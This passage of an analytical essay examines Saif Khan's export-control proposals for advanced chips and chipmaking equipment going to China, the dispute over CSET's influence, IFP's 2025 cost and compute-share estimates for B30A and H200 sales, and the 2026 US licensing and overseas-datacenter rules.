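The equipment controls closely match Khan's plan, and their 16 nm threshold was one of the options he had analysed. The United States acted before its partners had agreed, which was riskier than the sequence he had recommended. But Alan Estevez, who headed BIS, defended going first in terms Khan had also used, telling an audience that it showed the United States had "skin in the game".

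The ban on advanced chips departed from what Khan and Flynn had proposed. They had wanted China to keep buying chips from democracies, which could then cut off particular users. A government that refuses every buyer can no longer use that threat, and it gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei instead.

CSIS explains why the administration stopped trying to separate civilian from military buyers. In 2015 the United States blocked Intel from selling its advanced Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds military supercomputers. The university got the chips through shell companies and used them to keep building leading supercomputers. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which gives the armed forces access to the best commercial technology, made civilian and military buyers even harder to separate. This is strong evidence against relying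 on a buyer's promises, which was the weak point of Khan's earlier proposals.

The government's aims were also broader than those Khan had set for chip controls in 2021. In December 2023, he testified that the October update was meant to "control access to computing power" to limit both military AI and the development of next-generation models. If next-generation models are themselves the concern, checking for military use is not enough, because civilian buyers could also train them. Khan was speaking for the department, so the testimony is weak evidence of his own view at the time. He did not explain in it when or why he had come to accept a broader ban, which he defended in his own name in 2025.

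In 2021 Khan feared that broad limits on chip sales would do severe and lasting harm to American companies. That did not happen to Nvidia in the first two years of the controls. According to Berman and Chen, its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, even as China's share of its sales fell from 21 to 13 percent. This is an imperfect test of his concern, because Nvidia was still selling chips to China that were designed to stay within the limits, and demand for AI chips was growing rapidly elsewhere.

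### The dispute over CSET's influence

Some critics see the controls as the work of a small, well-funded network. Jacob Davis, who later used DeepSeek's success to attack the same policy, made this case in Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), arguing that longtermists were key players in the October 2022 decision. Longtermists hold that protecting the distant future is a leading moral priority, and many worry about catastrophe from advanced AI. Davis named Khan among the most significant advocates of restrictions to come out of CSET, citing his publications, his 2021 Senate testimony and his move to the NSC. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he wrote that the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET.

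The money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps with longtermism. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The article is about AI regulation rather than chips, and its sharpest ethical criticism concerns fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded while they worked in congressional offices. A CSET spokesperson replied that the centre has "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson said that many of its grantees do not share its concerns about catastrophic risks.

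Davis is right that CSET mattered. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Berman and Chen that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence were the two most influential outside institutions on these policies. The two were not fully independent, because Matheny also sat on the commission. But Davis's evidence that CSET directed the policy consists mostly of who held which jobs and similarities between texts. He notes, for example, that BIS justified the controls by citing China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, as a CSET paper might, but officials worried about weapons could have written the same passage without reading CSET's work.

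Funders often support people who already agree with them, so a shared outlook does not show that the grants changed anyone's conclusions. But the grants did pay for the detailed research that Khan and his colleagues took into government, and that gave the funder influence even if it never chose a recommendation.

Defenders can also point to support from both parties. Republicans in Congress welcomed the controls and asked for more, and in 2023 a Republican-led House committee criticised BIS for putting companies' commercial interests ahead of national security. That support came after the controls were introduced, so it does not show who designed them. The first Trump administration's actions are better evidence, since it had already restricted Huawei and SMIC and pressed the Dutch to withhold ASML's best machines. Washington was moving towards controls before Khan and his colleagues took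 office, although the ban on selling advanced AI chips to anyone in China was new.

Davis also blamed the controls for damaging global supply chains. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* accepted that CSET had been a major contributor but rejected this charge, arguing that most fabs had spare capacity at the time and that memory-chip makers' profits were falling because of an ordinary slump in demand. The commenter agreed with Davis that the controls had increased tensions with China and found this fairly concerning.

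## The case against selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China, 2025–2026

In late 2025, Khan and IFP colleagues wrote two reports defending a broad ban on advanced chip sales. In October the White House was considering letting Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its flagship Blackwell chip, the B300. By December it had rejected B30A sales and was considering sales of the H200, the best chip of Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper.

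### Price-performance in large clusters

In August 2025 President Trump suggested that he might approve a Blackwell chip with 30 to 50 percent of its performance removed. The rumoured B30A fitted that description. It would have one processor die and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory, compared with two dies and eight stacks in the B300, and would sell for about half the price.

The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) objects to this plan mainly because developers train leading models on thousands of linked chips, so a Chinese laboratory could make up for a slower chip by buying twice as many. Khan and his co-authors therefore compare whole clusters by price-performance, the computing obtained per dollar.

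They estimate that an eight-chip B30A server would cost 55 percent as much as a B300 server. Two of them do the work of one B300 server, so the hardware costs 1.1 times as much. The pair also needs twice the networking equipment, but uses only about 0.8 times the energy. In the clusters that Epoch AI has studied, servers make up 71 percent of the cost, networking 19 percent and energy 10 percent:

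0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The B30A cluster costs about 24 percent more than an equal B300 cluster. The report rounds this to 20 percent and says Chinese state subsidies could easily cover it. Nobody had published a price for a B30A server, so the 55 percent figure is a guess based on the H20, an earlier chip that Nvidia had weakened for China. The conclusion would hold even if the guess were fairly far off. At 65 percent, the B30A cluster would still cost less than 1.4 times as much as the B300 cluster.

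### Counting one year's chips

The October report estimates how much new computing power each country would obtain in 2026, measured in B300-equivalents. Khan and his co-authors assumed that the stock of Nvidia chips would grow 2.3-fold during the year, which put Nvidia's output at 4.34 million. They divided this by 0.63, Nvidia's share of the TSMC packaging capacity that nearly all American AI chips use, to get 6.89 million for all American firms. For China, they averaged a low and a high forecast of Huawei's output and added 50% for other Chinese chip companies, which gave 167,000.

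If China gets no American chips, the United States gets 5.17 million B300-equivalents, 31 times China's 167,000. This estimate assumes that American buyers get 75 percent of the American chips not sold to China and that partner countries get the rest.

Smuggling changes the result considerably. If China smuggles 4 percent of American output, the share the authors infer from 2024 estimates, it gains another 276,000, which is more than it makes itself. If American firms cannot make more chips to replace the smuggled ones, the United States gets 4.96 million and China 443,000, a ratio of 11.2. The table gives the American advantage in each case.

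| Case for 2026 | American firms can expand output | Output is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| Nvidia sells China 26% of its planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia sells China 45% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| All American chip firms sell China 45% | 1.6 | China leads by 1.1 |

(The report's text gives 31 percent for the case that yields 1.6, but the arithmetic requires 45.)

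The report's summary compares a US advantage of 31x with one of "less than 4x". The 31x figure assumes perfect enforcement, which the United States has never had. A fairer measure of how much legal sales would reduce the advantage starts from about 11x, which allows for smuggling. On these figures, smuggling alone shrinks the advantage by nearly as large a factor as the smallest programme of legal sales would.

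The ratio of 31 is also the number in the table most sensitive to error, because its denominator is small and uncertain. If China made 267,000 B300-equivalents instead of 167,000, the ratio would drop to 19. The same error would lower the 4.0 only to 3.7.

The model has some larger gaps. It counts only one year's new chips, although developers also use those already installed. The October report itself puts the American lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about fivefold. The figures for Chinese demand are guesses by analogy. The 26 percent figure was China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls, and the 45 percent figure comes from Chinese stockpiling of chipmaking equipment in 2024. The model also assigns each chip to its buyer, so a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia counts as a partner's chip. The model also relied on rumoured specifications for the B30A.

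### The H200

The H200 was a harder case for Khan, since it was an older chip and Nvidia advertised Blackwells as 30 times better at inference. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) breaks that figure into parts:

- Nvidia had the Blackwell calculate with 4-bit numbers and the H200 with 8-bit numbers, which doubled the gap.
- The test used a workload that needs many tightly linked chips. Nvidia links Blackwells in groups of 72 and H200s in groups of eight, which accounts for a factor of 3.5.
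- Nvidia compared single chips and ignored the H200's lower price, worth a factor of 2.5.

Together these come to about 18, which leaves Blackwells with a 1.7-fold advantage per dollar. This assumes that Chinese engineers could link H200s in larger groups, as an earlier Nvidia system did but current ones do not. If they could not, industry experts told the authors, Blackwells would be 2.5 to 5 times better value for typical uses of the large models that need such links. For many other workloads, the two chips are nearly equal.

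Matching one B300 server in 8-bit training takes 2.25 H200 servers. By the report's figures, those servers cost 1.23 times as much, with 2.25 times the networking and about 1.5 times the energy. With the same weights as before, the cluster costs about 1.45 times as much, which the report rounds to 50 percent extra. The report also notes that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 ran mainly on Hopper chips.

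That premium depends on whether developers train with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers. A B300 runs three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones, while an H200 runs no faster. Companies had not yet used 4-bit numbers in large-scale training. If they learned to, an H200 cluster would offer 20 percent of a B300 cluster's price-performance instead of 70 percent.

The December forecasts are therefore ranges. With no exports or smuggling, the American advantage is a factor of 21 to 49. With unrestricted H200 sales, it falls to between 1.2 and 6.7 according to the report's summary. The body gives 1.3 to 4.0 for 8-bit work, and 2.1 to 6.7 if American companies make full use of 4-bit calculation. The summary and body therefore differ only slightly at the low end, and in both, H200 sales reduce the American lead less than B30A sales would have.

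The December report gives a reason to care about total compute that Khan's 2020 papers did not. If AI systems do a larger share of AI research, the country that can run more of them may improve its models faster. Khan also contributed to a CSET workshop report on automating AI research, published in January 2026.

### Whether sales would hold back Huawei

Supporters argue that selling the chips keeps China dependent on American technology and takes customers from Huawei, which would otherwise use the revenue to improve. ITIF, a Washington think tank, made this case in December 2025. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) adds that strict controls may fail anyway while shutting American suppliers out of the largest chip market. It also relies on the view that AI progress had plateaued, and progress has been fast since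 then. But the worry about losing the market doesn't depend on that view.

Khan and his co-authors answer that Huawei is short of chips and has customers for all it can make. They estimate that in 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for advanced processor dies, adjusted for quality. Chinese factories also discard a far larger share of their dies as defective, and accounting for this raises their estimate to 170 to 180 times.

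Memory is an even tighter limit. The report estimates that China's 2026 output of high-bandwidth memory would be enough for 275,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, or 55,000 B300-equivalents. That is a third of the Chinese output the model assumes, so the rest would need stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

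If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, an Nvidia chip sold to China adds to the country's supply of AI chips without displacing a Huawei sale. The authors also expect Beijing to reserve customers for domestic chips regardless of US policy. By October 2025, Chinese regulators had barred purchases of Nvidia's H20.

A better argument for sales is that Huawei's software is unreliable, and skilled developers who have to use its chips will help fix it. The December report responds in a footnote that the Chinese government had already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, which led to a failed training run, even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips. The report concludes that Chinese laboratories will improve Huawei's software with or without American sales, and that better software is of little use without more chips.

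The reply about manufacturing is convincing as long as the shortage lasts. The December report cites a forecast by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, that SMIC would make 2.75 times as many Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026 as in the first. If memory production caught up, Huawei would eventually have to compete for buyers, and Nvidia's presence would matter again. So the case against selling chips depends on the equipment controls that Khan proposed in 2019–2021. The October report recommends a complete ban on selling China immersion lithography machines and tighter enforcement on memory.

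Later papers provide little independent check on the output forecast. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* and Feith's June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (Feith 2026) both use IFP's estimates of Chinese production. Feith did give newer evidence on chip quality, testifying that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, which had been on the market for three months, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. This is consistent with the December report's forecast that Huawei would not have a chip equal to the H200 before the end of 2027.

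### The change from 2020

Khan had earlier planned to keep China dependent by selling it chips, and he expected civilian sales to hold back Chinese factories. The 2025 reports instead say that sales would have little effect on those factories. Neither mentions the earlier position or explains the change.

Circumstances can explain part of the difference. The 2020 plan required China to lose the ability to make advanced chips. If China already has almost no such ability, it depends on foreign chips whether or not it is allowed to buy them, so selling them is a poor way to create dependence. But this doesn't explain why Khan changed his position on private companies. In 2021 he was content for them to buy advanced chips for peaceful purposes, and in 2025 he treated every chip they bought as reducing the American lead. By then he wanted to limit the total computing power in China, as the US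 government had since 2022.

The 2025 reports discuss how Beijing might use import bans as leverage over Washington, but they do not assess how much leverage Washington loses by selling China no AI chips.

### What the two governments did

In November 2025, Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A to China. Khan wanted this outcome, though nothing in the reports shows that they influenced it. On 8 December, the day after IFP's second report appeared, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the government would take a 25 percent fee, and the policy also covered AMD's comparable MI325X chip.

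The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. BIS would now judge applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at about 15,800, qualifies, whereas the B30A's estimated 30,000 would not. An exporter must certify that:

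- sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers;
- shipments of the product to China will stay at or below half of those to American customers;
- the Chinese buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

An independent American laboratory must also test the chips in the United States before they go to China. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains that the government combined several legal mechanisms to make a 25 percent import tariff work as an export fee. If Nvidia passed the whole fee on to its customers, the premium for an H200 training cluster could rise from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

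The first certification deals with Khan's concern about fixed supply, and the limit on shipments makes his unrestricted scenarios unlikely. IAPS estimated an initial limit of 900,000 H200-equivalents, rising by 150,000 a quarter.

Licensing data released in November 2026 can be used to test how much the limit mattered. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. One B300 has the TPP of about 3.8 H200s. If smuggling is left out and every chip is treated as an H200, the October model implies that the approved sales would reduce the American advantage from 31 to about 13, and that approving every request would have reduced it to about 5. Khan's guesses about Chinese demand were therefore reasonable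 estimates of how much sellers hoped to ship.

These figures were much too high as a forecast of what would arrive. In early November 2026, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing did not want to rely more on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes a partial loosening, under which most licensed chips still had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough power to run them.

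AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. At $40,000 a chip, the lowest price in IFP's report, that revenue represents at most 60,000 H200s, equal to about a tenth of the Chinese output that IFP forecast for the year. The Hong Kong stock roughly equals a full year of that output, so Beijing could nearly double China's new supply by letting the chips in.

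Both sides of the debate had expected China to buy the chips. Khan and his co-authors wrote in October 2025 that Chinese import restrictions would probably be short-lived or narrow if Beijing wanted to avoid falling further behind. A year later, the restrictions were still blocking most of the chips. Beijing has protected domestic suppliers more firmly than even Khan predicted, despite strong demand from Chinese technology companies. This is a bigger problem for supporters of sales, because China cannot become dependent on chips it refuses to buy.

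The approvals also bear on Khan's earlier hope of selling only to peaceful buyers. According to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. The Defense Department has identified all three as having ties to the Chinese military. Approval does not mean the chips were sold, and BIS says the January rule added significant security requirements. Still, the list suggests that few large Chinese technology companies would pass the test Khan proposed in 2021.

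### Chips that never enter China

Throughout 2026 American officials also worried about the newer Blackwells, which the United States had never agreed to sell to China. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, reported in June that Chinese firms might have obtained them through subsidiaries abroad, and that new guidance was meant to close the loophole. Chinese companies could also rent them. The United States is investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose computing power Chinese firms use remotely, diverted restricted chips to China.

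On 16 November BIS issued a rule intended to keep companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Chip exporters and data centres must check who owns or controls their customers. Sellers also need licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and companies with sales under way have 90 days to get them.

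The new rule goes well beyond the customer checks that Khan proposed for cloud companies in 2021, and it addresses the gap in his 2025 model, which counted rented chips as belonging to partner countries. How much of the gap it closes will depend on enforcement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes enforcement as leaky and predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI. In April, Congress was still considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are. The October report had cited that bill as an example of the enforcement its no-smuggling case requires.

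Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that the proper restrictions were now in place and that older Nvidia chips needed no further ones. Nine days later Kevin Hassett, another administration official, was more open to changing them. Deccan Chronicle's *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that he also promised stricter procedures for sales of the next generation of advanced chips.
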